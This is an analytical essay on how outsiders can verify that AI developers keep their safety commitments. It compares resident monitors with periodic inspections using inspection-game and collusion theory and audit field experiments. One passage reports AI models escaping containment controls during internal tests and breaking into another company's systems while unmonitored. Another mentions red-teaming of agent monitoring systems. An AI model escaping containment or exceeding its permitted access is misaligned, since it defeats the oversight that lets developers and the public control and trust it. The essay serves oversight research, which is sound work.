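# Resident monitors or periodic inspections: how to check that AI developers keep their safety commitments

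## Safety commitments and the two ways of checking them

AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, have publicly promised to test those models for dangerous abilities, contain them during development, guard them against theft, and report or stop when the risks rise. Each such promise is a safety commitment, whether the developer made it in its own policy, in a contract, in a voluntary accord or under a law. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first company policy of this kind in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a 2026 analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports that eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on these policies.

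AI developers still mostly check for themselves whether they keep their safety commitments. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact before publication. Outsiders can check a developer in two main ways. They can place people inside the company with standing access, or they can inspect it periodically. Nobody has yet tested the two methods against each other at an AI developer, so any comparison has to rely on theory, on experiments and records from other industries, and on the short history of outsiders working with AI companies.

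### What developers have promised

The commitments fall into four kinds, and they differ a good deal in what a breach leaves behind.

One kind of commitment is testing before release. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which was in force until February 2026, a model needed a full assessment once it was notably more capable than the last model Anthropic had fully assessed. Anthropic defined this as either a fourfold rise in "effective compute", a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more computing power, or six months' worth of new methods for drawing ability out of a model. Staff then wrote up the results, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decided whether to release the model. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a similar policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and promised when revising it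 to keep publishing its test findings with each frontier release.

These tests leave dated documents, and the release is public, so anyone who has both dates can check which came first. The quality of a test is harder to judge afterwards. Anthropic (2026) still lists on its policy page the lapses it found when it reviewed its first year under the policy. One round of evaluations finished three days after the three-month deadline. Some evaluations also lacked basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as having it reason in writing before it answers. Anthropic judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal. Anyone could have caught the delay by checking the dates, but catching the weak testing took someone who had read the test set-up and knew what a good one looks like.

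Containment and limits on internal use apply before a model's public release. OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that, during internal cybersecurity tests in July 2026, its models got past controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The next month, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI described its work on stronger monitoring and containment at every stage of training. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that OpenAI had made monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, increasing their computing use by roughly 20%, and that nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped. A lapse in monitoring is hard to investigate later because there are no records of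 what the model did during it.

Anthropic's promise about internal models has a different gap. In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company promises to publish a risk analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks, of certain kinds, than any model it has already analysed in public. The 30 days start only when the company itself makes that determination, so if it never does, no analysis is due.

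Security and incident reporting are another kind of commitment. Most security commitments concern model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them has the model. Anthropic's 2025 policy set a standard, ASL-3, meant to stop most attackers other than states that specifically target the company. Anthropic expected the standard to require roughly 5–10% of its employees, and it planned audits that would sample whether the controls worked. Controls like these leave staffing lists, configuration files and access logs, which an auditor can sample months later. For incidents, Anthropic's current policy is to investigate and document staff reports of possible violations and update its board every quarter. If a report proves true and involves a material safety risk, the company promptly tells the board, and it "may" tell the public. Unless a law requires more, an incident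 can therefore be fully documented inside the company without leaving any record outside it.

Conditions for pausing are the most demanding commitments. In 2025 Anthropic committed to pausing the training of any model that matched one already needing ASL-3 security, until it had that security in place. In August 2026 OpenAI stopped some of its reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Computing records would show such a halt, but if a developer failed to pause when it should have, they would show what looks like ordinary training. The breach becomes visible only if someone had concluded that the condition for pausing was met, and developers have reason to avoid that conclusion. Williams and Freund report that this was one of Anthropic's own arguments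 against its old policy, since crossing a threshold brought costly safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare the threshold crossed.

The choice between resident monitors and periodic inspections depends largely on record-keeping, and a developer can make promises about that too. The February version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out a plan for an "eyes on everything" state, in which the company would keep central logs of all critical AI-development work and use AI to search them for problems. Anthropic treats such goals as ones it will publicly grade itself on, not as hard commitments. An inspector visiting in June could reconstruct a lapse from March if the logs were complete and the company could not edit them. Otherwise, only someone who was there in March would have much chance of detecting it.

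### Checking against a text that changes

A monitor can hold a developer only to the commitments in force at the time, and developers can change them. Anthropic's rewrite of its policy on 24 February 2026 is the clearest example so far.

Until then Anthropic had pledged not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund point out that this was not strictly an unconditional promise to pause, though many people read it as one. The 2023 version had an exception for an extreme emergency. Later versions had a broader exception in a footnote, under which Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

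The February version replaced the pledge with two narrower promises to delay. Both concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defined as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. To justify dropping the pledge, Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk depends on what all developers do, and that if one paused while the rest went on, the least careful would set the pace of development.

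- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make strong safety arguments, it will delay until it matches their level of risk reduction.

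In April Anthropic added a clarification that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. Nobody can enforce a freedom.

Anthropic's 2025 policy required, at a minimum, security against theft by states for a model that could dramatically accelerate AI research. A monitor who found that a foreign state could steal such a model's weights could have reported a breach, unless Anthropic had invoked the policy's footnote. In the 2026 policy, Anthropic recommends roughly that level of security to the whole industry but does not promise to adopt it alone. A monitor with the same evidence could now report a breach only if one of the two conditions for delay held. Both conditions depend on what competitors have built or are about to build, and a monitor inside Anthropic can see little of that. Anthropic concedes that in many cases it will not have enough information either.

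A monitor can now mainly check whether Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, its assessment of the dangers of its models, every three to six months, and whether its practice matches the report. The existing ASL-3 protections also remain a firm commitment. Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but changed their minds, because they think honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company would not keep. Many outsiders who follow the matter closely think Anthropic broke its commitments, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

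No monitor could have settled that dispute, because amending a policy is not the same as violating it. A monitor could check only whether the company followed its own rules for amendment, which require board approval, consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and publication by the day the change takes effect. Anthropic (2026) describes the trust on its transparency page as an independent body of trustees who have no financial stake in the company and can elect some of its directors.

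The wording also changes often. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026, so an annual reviewer would first have to work out which version applied on which day. The Decoder reported that in 2025 OpenAI reserved the option to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk did not increase. In August 2026 OpenAI announced another rewrite of its framework. Vague wording can do as much damage as revision. One critic argued in the post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the 2025 framework was not "much of a commitment" because it specified no level of assurance for OpenAI's safeguards.

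### Residents, visitors and the features that vary

A resident monitor is a person assigned by an outside body to a developer or a plant, with standing access that is usually on site. The United States posts resident inspectors at nuclear power plants. A periodic inspection is an outside examination of limited duration, such as an audit, a review or a visit. It may happen on a schedule, at random or after an incident. AI companies also speak of "embedded evaluators", some of whom are resident monitors while others come for short, narrow engagements.

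Anthropic's compliance review is a clear example of periodic inspection. About once a year, the company commissions a third party to assess whether it kept the main procedural commitments in its policy. The review does not cover substantive outcomes, so the reviewer could confirm that a Risk Report followed the right steps without assessing whether its conclusions were sound.

The two arrangements differ in six features, of which physical presence is the most obvious, and each can change without the others. The right-hand column below shows how these features apply to the outside experts who review Anthropic's Risk Reports under the July 2026 policy.

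| Feature | What can vary | Anthropic's outside reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Time on site | From a permanent posting to no visit at all | No posting; Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days of receipt |
| Access | From published documents to employee-level access, meaning the tools, records and staff open to an employee in similar work | The Risk Report with minimal redactions, plus some time for follow-up questions |
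| Selection and pay | The developer, a regulator or a third party may choose and pay the monitor | Anthropic selects, with the trust's approval; reviewers may hold no financial interest in Anthropic |
| Principal, the body to which the monitor answers | A regulator, the public, a treaty partner or the company itself | Normally the public; the trust can also ask for a review, public or private |
| Right to publish | From free publication to none; in between, the developer may hold a redaction right, a right to remove specified confidential material | Free to publish, criticism included, apart from confidential information |
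| Power to compel | From a polite request to a binding order for documents or a halt | None |

Even under this one policy, outsiders can have more access than some people on site. Anthropic commits to sharing the unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees, while ordinary staff receive a version with minimal redactions, which may protect trade secrets among other things. The outside reviewers between them receive every section, with cuts only where the law or the protection of Anthropic's legal rights requires them. A resident monitor with an ordinary employee's access could therefore see less of the report than reviewers who never visit. Short visits can also be thorough. A staff member from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking a subset of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's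 *Updates*.

Continuous checking also doesn't require a person on site. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose outside audits that use deep access to non-public information to verify developers' safety claims. They warn that an audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, because AI systems change constantly. They therefore propose that auditors examine slow-moving matters such as governance at intervals, return after a major release or a serious incident, and leave the fastest-changing parts to automated monitoring. They also grade audits on four levels by how much an auditor has to take on trust, without counting days on site. The lowest level, which they regard as the peak of current practice, still relies heavily on what the company chooses to provide. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out material deception, but Brundage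 and colleagues think the top two levels are not yet feasible.

A monitor's independence depends on how it is selected and paid, what other business it has with the firm, and who controls its methods and the publication of its findings. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and they call for urgent work on ways of funding audits that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. The power to compel a firm includes the power to open an inquiry. Anthropic's policy requires it to arrange an outside review only when the trust asks for one, or when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and the company's leaders, its board or the trust judge the public version significantly redacted. A reviewer who grows suspicious between reports cannot open an inquiry.

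### From breach to correction

Suppose a developer has promised to test every new model for sabotage, meaning a tendency to secretly damage the code or research it handles, before its engineers start using the model. A team in a hurry skips the test and gives a new model access to the company's code. Five things, together called the detection chain, have to happen before an outside monitor gets the violation corrected.

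1. The evidence has to lie within the monitor's access. Here it consists of the date on which the model went into use and a test log with no entry for it. A resident whose account does not open the deployment system has only half of that. A visitor who works from a list of models that the company drew up has nothing to go on if the company left this one off.

2. The monitor has to notice it. A skipped test produces no document, so someone has to compare the models in use with the tests on file. A resident may simply hear over lunch that the new model is already running. A visitor who picks ten of forty models at random has a one-in-four chance of picking this one.

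3. The monitor has to recognise it as a breach. The team may answer that the model is a minor update of one that passed. Under a rule like Anthropic's of 2025 that could be a good defence, since a model that was not notably more capable than the last needed no further testing. The monitor has to know the rule and understand the model well enough to judge the claim.

4. The monitor has to report it to the principal. A resident who hears that the team will run the test next week may leave it at that. A visitor may write the finding up and then lose the telling detail to the developer's redaction right.

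5. Someone has to act: take the model out of use, run the test, and look for damage in the code it has already written. If the principal cannot order this and the company does not volunteer it, the result is a well-documented breach and nothing more.

The detection delay is the time between the start of a breach and its discovery by someone who can report it. If the breach starts in March and the visitor discovers it in June, the delay is three months, and the model may have written much of the company's code by then. The team might also have run the test in May and filed the result. The records will then look complete in June unless the file has a date the visitor can trust.

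The probability that the breach ends in a correction is p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅, where each term is the probability that a step succeeds given that the earlier ones did. With an 80% chance at every step, that comes to about 33%. Strengthening a step that already works well achieves little while a weak one remains. If four steps each succeed 90% of the time and reporting succeeds only 10% of the time, the total is 6.6%, and a monitor who noticed everything would raise it only to 7.3%. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones at an AI developer. But two arrangements with the same overall success rate could need quite different repairs, so it is useful to ask at which step resident monitors and visiting inspectors each fail.

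## What theory predicts about constant presence and occasional visits

Since the 1960s, economists and game theorists have studied how an authority with few inspectors can get others to follow rules. Their starting point is a comparison of costs. A firm that breaks a commitment gains something, b, such as the weeks it saves by skipping a test. It also runs a probability P of detection, and if someone detects the breach, the firm pays a penalty F. A firm that cares about nothing else complies when

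P × F > b

Monitoring deters a firm from breaking a commitment when P × F exceeds b, the firm's gain from breaking it. P is the probability that the first four steps of the detection chain succeed, up to the monitor's report, and F is the firm's loss from the last step. If b is 10 and F is 20, P has to exceed 0.5. If F were 100, P would only have to exceed 0.1. If F is zero, monitoring can't deter the firm, even if the monitor catches every violation.

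For a resident monitor, P accumulates from a small chance of detection each day on site. A visiting inspector has one larger chance, which may come at the wrong time, plus whatever evidence remains in the records. Most of the theory concerns when an honest inspector should visit. A smaller part considers inspectors who may be dishonest, and its results are less favourable to resident monitors.

### Why an inspector randomises

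An inspection game is a mathematical model of an inspector and a party that may want to break a rule. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes the aim as finding a scheme that ideally induces legal behaviour. It assumes that any violation is strategic, so the violator picks whatever time and method suit it best. *Chapter 51 Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) treats inspection as an extension of hypothesis testing, in which an inspector decides from limited data whether something is wrong. Unlike in ordinary statistics, the data come from someone who may know the test and want to pass it.

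A simple game with invented payoffs explains why inspectors randomise. Each day the inspector either visits or stays away, and the firm either cheats or complies. Cheating earns the firm 10, but a visit always uncovers it, and the penalty is 20. A visit costs the inspector 1, while undetected cheating does harm that the inspector values at 50. If the inspector never visits, the firm cheats, which gives the inspector a reason to visit. If the inspector always visits, the firm complies, and the inspector would then rather save the cost of visiting. Neither plan is stable, so the inspector visits at random.

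The game is in equilibrium only when both sides randomise, each at a rate that leaves the other indifferent between its options. The inspector visits on half of all days, because 0.5 × 20 = 10, and the firm cheats on 2% of days, because 0.02 × 50 = 1. Doubling the penalty would halve the number of visits but leave the cheating at 2%, since the firm's rate depends only on the inspector's costs.

The inspector can do better by committing to visit on slightly more than half of all days. If the firm believes this commitment, its best reply is never to cheat. The game theorist Bernhard von Stengel makes a similar point about longer games in a talk summary published by MS2Discovery, a Canadian research institute. He says the inspector can induce legal behaviour by committing to a randomised strategy, as long as it has inspections left.

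That last proviso is a problem for any monitor that must make a fixed number of visits. Suppose a reviewer comes once each calendar year, on a random day. If the visit falls on 1 March, the firm knows there won't be another until January. An inspector can avoid this by keeping the chance of a visit the same every day, whatever happened the day before (a constant hazard rate). The firm can and should know the rate, but it can't use the date of one visit to predict the next. Anthropic, by contrast, has a good idea of when its yearly compliance review will come.

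### Random visits and fixed dates

Random timing is not always best, though. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) compares it with fixed dates in a model where a firm's quality is either high or low and changes from time to time. Effort makes improvement likelier and decline less likely, but even full effort cannot guarantee high quality. A regulator can pay for an inspection that reveals the firm's current quality exactly, and it publishes the result. The firm's income rises with its reputation, which is the public's estimate of its quality. The regulator imposes no fines and commits in advance to a complete inspection policy.

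In this model, effort pays off only if the quality it produces lasts until the next inspection. Varas and colleagues show that the firm will make full effort if and only if, at every moment t,

E[e^(−(r+λ)(T−t))] ≥ k(r+λ)/λ

Here T is the date of the next inspection, r is the firm's discount rate, λ is the rate at which quality changes, and k is the cost of effort. The left side is the weight the firm gives to the next inspection. It shrinks as the inspection gets further away, because the firm is impatient and because the results of today's effort may have worn off by then.

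With fixed dates, the firm's incentive is weakest just after an inspection, when the next one is furthest off. The regulator has to make the gap short enough to keep the firm working on that first day, so for the rest of the cycle the incentive is stronger than it needs to be. With a constant hazard rate, the expected wait is the same every day, so the incentive never has to be stronger than necessary. If quality changes at a rate of once a year, k is 0.5 and r is small enough to ignore, a regulator with fixed dates has to inspect every 8.3 months, or 1.44 times a year. A regulator who inspects at random needs only one inspection a year on average.

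But a regulator may also want the information for its own sake, for instance to find a hazard before it causes a disaster. A second inspection a week after the first would tell it very little, since quality has probably not changed, so it does better to wait until it is uncertain again. Varas and colleagues find that fixed dates are best when the regulator mainly wants information, and random dates are best when it mainly wants to give firms incentives. If both matter, the best policy can be a mixture. After an inspection, each firm gets a "holiday" with no visits. When the holiday ends, the regulator inspects a fraction of the firms immediately and selects from the rest at random, at a constant rate.

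This model has no resident monitors, but it indicates when occasional visits stop being enough. With the numbers above, the regulator needs about one random inspection for each change in quality. That means one visit a year if quality changes yearly, but one a week if it changes weekly, which is close to having a resident monitor. The skill of an AI developer's security team probably changes over months, while whether anyone is monitoring a particular training run can change in an afternoon.

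An inspection in this model reveals only the firm's present state. If the firm keeps complete logs that it cannot edit, an inspector can also discover past lapses, and the firm can no longer hide them by behaving well just before a visit. Random timing is then no longer automatically best, and the best timing depends on the kind of work the firm does.

Suppose that inspections reveal every past lapse, and that an authority will shut down a project if the firm fails one. Diligent work can lead to a breakthrough that completes the project, and neglect can lead to a breakdown that destroys it. The question is whether the firm's diligence has more effect on the rate of breakthroughs or the rate of breakdowns.

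- If diligence speeds up breakthroughs more than it delays breakdowns, as in research, the cheapest policy that keeps the firm working is to inspect at equal intervals.
- If diligence delays breakdowns more than it speeds up breakthroughs, as in guarding a nuclear plant, the cheapest policy is to inspect at random with a constant hazard rate.
- If the two effects are equal, both policies cost the same.

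This is because neglect changes how much a firm fears a distant inspection. A firm that neglects maintenance may well have an accident before a distant inspection, so it worries mainly about those that could happen soon, and random timing means one always could. A firm that neglects research only delays its success. It expects the project to continue, so it still fears an inspection on a known later date, and the authority saves money by waiting.

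Guarding model weights and containing models under test are maintenance in this sense, which favours unannounced visits. The case for them is stronger if evidence fades once the firm returns to good conduct, because the firm can clean up before a visit it expects. However, if neglect leaves evidence only some of the time, two visits close together are wasteful, and the best policy may be a period without visits followed by visits at random times. All of this assumes that somebody can shut the project down, which the outside reviewers of Anthropic's Risk Reports cannot do.

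*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a predictable schedule may give a developer time to curate documents or influence how staff behave. In a field experiment reported in *Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation* (2018), fish vendors hid their hake about 3.5 times as often when inspections were frequent and predictable as they did under other regimes. Evaluators could instead review a developer whenever something important changes, but *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* points out that the developer would have to tell them about the change, and the two might disagree about whether it called for a new review.

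The case for inspecting on fixed dates is stronger when a firm has to report its own breaches. *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) models an authority that wants a firm both to comply and to disclose any lapse, but can verify compliance only through costly inspections. Wagner and Knoepfle find that the authority achieves maximum compliance by inspecting at predetermined times, in regular cycles that it suspends while the firm is reporting a breach. These inspections mostly test whether the firm's reports are true. Under many commitments on AI incidents, the developer is likewise supposed to report first.

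A shortage of inspectors can also favour predictable checks. Varas and colleagues cite a 2006 result by the economist Edward Lazear, who concluded that monitoring should be predictable when it is very costly and random otherwise. Suppose a developer has ten commitments, gains 10 from breaking each one, and faces a penalty of 20 for each breach found, and that a check always finds a breach. If a visitor has time to check three commitments and picks them at random, each breach has a 30% chance of being caught. Deterrence requires 50%, so the developer breaks all ten. If the visitor announces which three, the developer keeps those three. With time for six, random checking raises the chance to 60% and protects all ten. A small monitoring body might therefore do better to name a few commitments that it will certainly check.

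In the models so far, the method of inspection is fixed. *Dynamic Monitoring Design* (Wong 2022) lets the authority choose what kind of signal it receives as well as when. The best signals for sustaining effort are rare, informative pieces of bad news that arrive at random and lead to immediate dismissal. Such monitoring is more like an alarm than an audit. A resident could provide it, and so could software that searches a developer's logs, as long as someone outside the company received the alert.

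### When the monitor sides with the firm

The models so far all assume that inspectors report what they find. Collusion models drop that assumption and are directly relevant to capture, in which a monitor gradually comes to serve the interests or adopt the outlook of the firm it watches.

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) studies a chain of three parties: a principal, a supervisor and an agent who does the work. In its example, an engineer samples the pieces that a worker makes and reports the number of faulty ones to an owner who cannot see the faults. If the owner can observe every payment between the engineer and the worker, the owner can pay the engineer a fixed salary, which leaves the engineer no reason to lie.

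If the worker can secretly reward the engineer, the engineer will not report honestly. Whenever the worker faces a penalty for faulty pieces, both can gain if the engineer reports fewer faults and they share what the worker saves. In this extreme case the engineer is useless, so the owner would not hire one. The owner can recover some control by tying the engineer's reward to an outcome that everyone can see and that depends on the true quality. For an AI developer, a serious incident that later became public might be such an outcome, but the monitor's principal would not want to wait for one.

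Tirole stresses that the secret reward is usually not money. Workers reward a helpful foreman by not striking or complaining. Defence contractors give jobs to civil servants they have dealt with, and can always say they hired them for talent. Mutual affection and respect are rewards too. No court would enforce such bargains, so they depend mostly on each side doing the other favours because they will meet again.

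Long relationships therefore make collusion easier. Tirole uses this to explain why large organisations rotate their supervisors, and why they pay consultants who often have only limited access to information. A resident monitor has better access to the evidence than a consultant, but also more favours to return, and so more reason to keep quiet about what it finds.

A resident has a long relationship with both the firm and the body that sent them, but Tirole thinks the tie to the firm is often stronger. The firm knows what it did, and often what the resident saw, so it can tell whether the resident has kept their side of a bargain. The body that sent the resident usually cannot. If a resident noticed a missing test but filed a clean report, the developer would know, but the regulator could not tell that anything had been left out.

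The remedies that Tirole discusses include rotation and strict rules. Strict rules help because a supervisor without discretion has fewer favours to offer. A resident who must report every missing test, with no power to decide that one is minor, is harder to win over than one who uses judgement. But strict rules also leave no use for the resident's judgement, which is often the reason for having someone on site. The principal can also send in someone independent, though Tirole doubts that this solves everything: "Who will take care of the caretakers?"

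*Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1993) models a principal who can use two kinds of auditor. Internal auditors cost nothing but may collude with the manager they audit, while external auditors are costly but never collude. The internal auditor resembles a resident monitor and the external auditor a visiting inspector, although in practice resident monitors are costly too and visiting inspectors can be bribed.

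In Kofman and Lawarree's model, penalties can replace monitoring only up to a point. A higher penalty F always helps under the deterrence condition, but it also raises the bribe a manager may offer, and so the cost of preventing collusion. They find that maximum deterrence is undesirable even when punishments have no upper limit and auditing is free.

In an invented example, a firm owes 20 if anyone reports its breach, and an insider who covers it up would lose a job worth 60 if an outsider exposed the cover-up. Outsiders repeat the work behind a random quarter of the insider's clean reports (a "back-check") and always find the truth. The firm will then pay at most 15 for silence, because it still has a one-in-four chance of owing the 20. The insider wants at least 15 to risk the job, so neither side gains from a bribe any more. If the penalty doubles to 40, the firm will pay up to 30 at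 the same rate of checking, and the outsiders have to back-check 40% of clean reports to stop the deal.

*On the optimality of allowing collusion* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1996) models a principal that cannot tell honest auditors from dishonest ones. To prevent collusion, the principal has to reward all auditors for refusing bribes, including those who would have refused anyway. If it allows collusion, the dishonest auditors weaken deterrence. When few monitors are corruptible, a principal may reasonably prefer to tolerate some collusion.

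A monitor can also help a firm by not looking. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, distinguish a deal to misreport what a supervisor found from a deal, made beforehand, to stop monitoring. They find that the principal can ignore deals to stop monitoring under certain conditions, which depend on how readily supervision produces information. At an AI developer, a resident who doesn't look breaks the detection chain at noticing rather than at reporting. A back-check can expose a false report by comparing it with the evidence, but a resident who never opened the deployment log can plausibly say that nothing came to their attention.

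### A worked example

The two lines of theory pull in different directions, and a small calculation can show where each one wins. All the figures are illustrative.

A developer breaks a commitment for 20 days. It gains 10, and it would pay a penalty of 20 if caught, so P has to exceed 0.5. One arrangement is a visit at a random time, once per 182 days. The chance that it falls within the breach is 20/182, or about 11%. A visitor who arrives during the breach detects it with probability 0.8. A visitor who arrives afterwards has only the records, which reveal it with probability 0.5. So

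P = 0.11 × 0.8 + 0.89 × 0.5 = 0.53

This is just enough, and it comes almost entirely from the records. If staff can erase or alter them, leaving only a 0.2 probability that the records reveal the breach, P falls to 0.27.

Under the other arrangement, a resident has a 5% chance of detecting the breach on each day it lasts. The chance of missing it on all 20 days is 0.95²⁰, or 0.36, so P is 0.64. If there is a 30% chance that the resident is captured and reports nothing, P falls to 0.7 × 0.64 = 0.45.

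| Arrangement | P | Expected penalty (P × 20) | Does it deter a gain of 10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random visit, durable records | 0.53 | 10.7 | Yes, barely |
| Random visit, erasable records | 0.27 | 5.3 | No |
| Resident, no capture | 0.64 | 12.8 | Yes |
| Resident, 30% chance of capture | 0.45 | 9.0 | No |

Without capture, the resident does better than the visitor whether or not the records last. Once the chance of capture passes 17%, the resident does worse than a visitor with durable records, and above 22% the resident no longer deters the breach. At 30%, the resident still does better than a visitor with erasable records.

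The quality of the records can also reverse the ranking. The visitor outperforms an uncaptured resident if records reveal a past breach more than 62% of the time. Better records can help a visiting inspector more than extra visits would. To reach a P of 0.5, the visitor would have to come about every 40 days if the records were erasable, but could still come every 182 days if they revealed a breach 46% of the time.

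The length of the breach matters too. If it lasts only five days, the resident's P drops to 0.23, while the visitor with durable records still has a P of 0.51, because a document showing a missed test remains after the breach ends. The two are about equal for a two-week breach. Residents do better when a breach is long and leaves few traces, and visitors do better when it is short and leaves good records.

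The resident's 5% a day also assumes that each day brings an independent chance. But a resident without an account on the deployment system lacks that access every day, so a longer posting would not help. A 30% chance of such a gap would lower P to 0.45, just as a 30% chance of capture does.

The deterrence condition does not depend on when the breach is detected. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, gives the inspector three aims: to deter illegal activity, to detect it with the highest possible probability if it happens anyway, and to detect it as soon as possible. In this example, a resident who finds the breach does so after about nine days on average. A visitor with durable records and evenly spaced visits takes about 86 days. If the breach is an unmonitored model with access to the company's code, those extra weeks could matter more than the difference between 0.53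 and 0.64.

### What the models leave out

Most of these models have a single inspector or supervisor, while an AI developer may face employees who report problems, several outside reviewers and automated monitoring at the same time. Several weak monitors together can deter a breach that none would deter alone. In the example, neither the resident with a 30% chance of capture nor the visitor with erasable records would deter the breach alone. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one reports the breach is 1 − 0.55 × 0.73, or 0.60, which is enough to deter it. But their failures may well not be independent, because both monitors might rely on the same incomplete log, or each might assume the other had checked it.

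The penalty in the deterrence condition is a fixed sum, but for a developer that has made voluntary commitments, much of the penalty is likely to be damage to its reputation, which depends on what becomes public and how seriously people take it. Varas and colleagues build their model on reputation, but they assume that the regulator publishes the exact result of every inspection. A developer with the right to redact findings could weaken the penalty without changing the chance of detection. Reputational penalties also fall only on firms whose breaches become public, so a developer that lets monitors in may look worse than a rival that behaves the same way but keeps them out.

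The condition also assumes that the firm knows it is breaking the rule and has decided that the gain is worth the risk. Some breaches are accidents that nobody in the company has noticed. A larger penalty might have persuaded OpenAI to monitor its models more closely before they got past their controls in July 2026, but it could not have made staff report an escape they did not know about. Self-reporting fails for the same reason, and in such cases a monitor is useful only for finding what the company has missed. The harm may grow every day until someone finds the breach, which makes the gap between nine days and 86 a stronger argument for resident monitors than anything in the deterrence condition.

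## Randomised experiments on auditors and inspectors

The collusion models predict that a monitor who depends on a firm will report fewer problems than exist. The inspection games predict that a firm will behave better if an inspector could arrive on any day. Economists have tested parts of both predictions on real auditors and inspectors, twice at factories in the Indian state of Gujarat and once at workplaces in California. In each case, firms were chosen at random for the new treatment. Random selection matters because inspectors usually go where they expect trouble, so simply comparing inspected and uninspected firms can make inspections look useless or even harmful.

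### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Since 1996 the High Court of Gujarat has required the state's more polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. An auditor spends about a day at the plant in each of three seasons, measures the pollution in its smoke and waste water, and reports to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The plant chooses the auditor and pays the fee. The formal safeguards are strict. An audit firm may serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator can strike off auditors who file false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 to carry out, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

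In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe how they tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help in 2009 and 2010, in an experiment on 473 small and medium-sized plants around Gujarat's two largest cities. The old system stayed in place for 240 of the plants, and the researchers changed four things for the other 233.

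- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Engineers from independent colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days after the audit visit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

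To identify false reports, the researchers needed independent readings from plants under the old system too. Near the end of the second year, the colleges made surprise visits to a sample of plants in both groups and measured the same pollutants at the same places as the auditors had. Auditors under the old system did not know these visits were possible, and the results had no effect on their pay. A single mismatch is weak evidence of false reporting, because emissions vary from day to day. But honest errors would fall both above and below the true figure and would not cluster just below a legal limit.

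Under the old system, the auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, which for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported 7% of plants above the limit, while the back-checks found 59% above it. The back-checks did not show the same cluster, as they would have if plants had been aiming to stay just under the limit to save money.

| | Old system, auditors | Old system, back-checks | New system, auditors | New system, back-checks |
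|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airborne-particle readings just under the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 19% | 39% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants within the limit | 85% | 56% | 67% | 62% |

Auditors under the old system thus falsely reported about 29% of all readings as within the limit. The new system cut that share by about 80%. As a rough measure of the detection chain, auditors reported about 35 of every 100 violations found in the back-checks under the old system and about 86 under the new one. In the earlier example, where a firm complies only if its chance of detection exceeds 50%, that increase would make a cheating firm comply.

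The improvement came from the same audit firms reporting differently, not from replacing bad auditors with good ones. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared reports by the same firm and found that it was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant under the new system. This is evidence against relying on a monitor's good character, since whether the same firms told the truth depended on who had chosen and paid them and whether anyone checked their work.

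Plants under the new system also polluted less than those under the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. At plants that discharged water without further treatment, one measure of organic waste averaged 191 milligrams per litre, against a limit of 30, and a fall of 0.21 standard deviations would be about 43 milligrams per litre. The size of the effect is uncertain because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. If the top 1% of readings are capped, it drops to 0.11 standard deviations.

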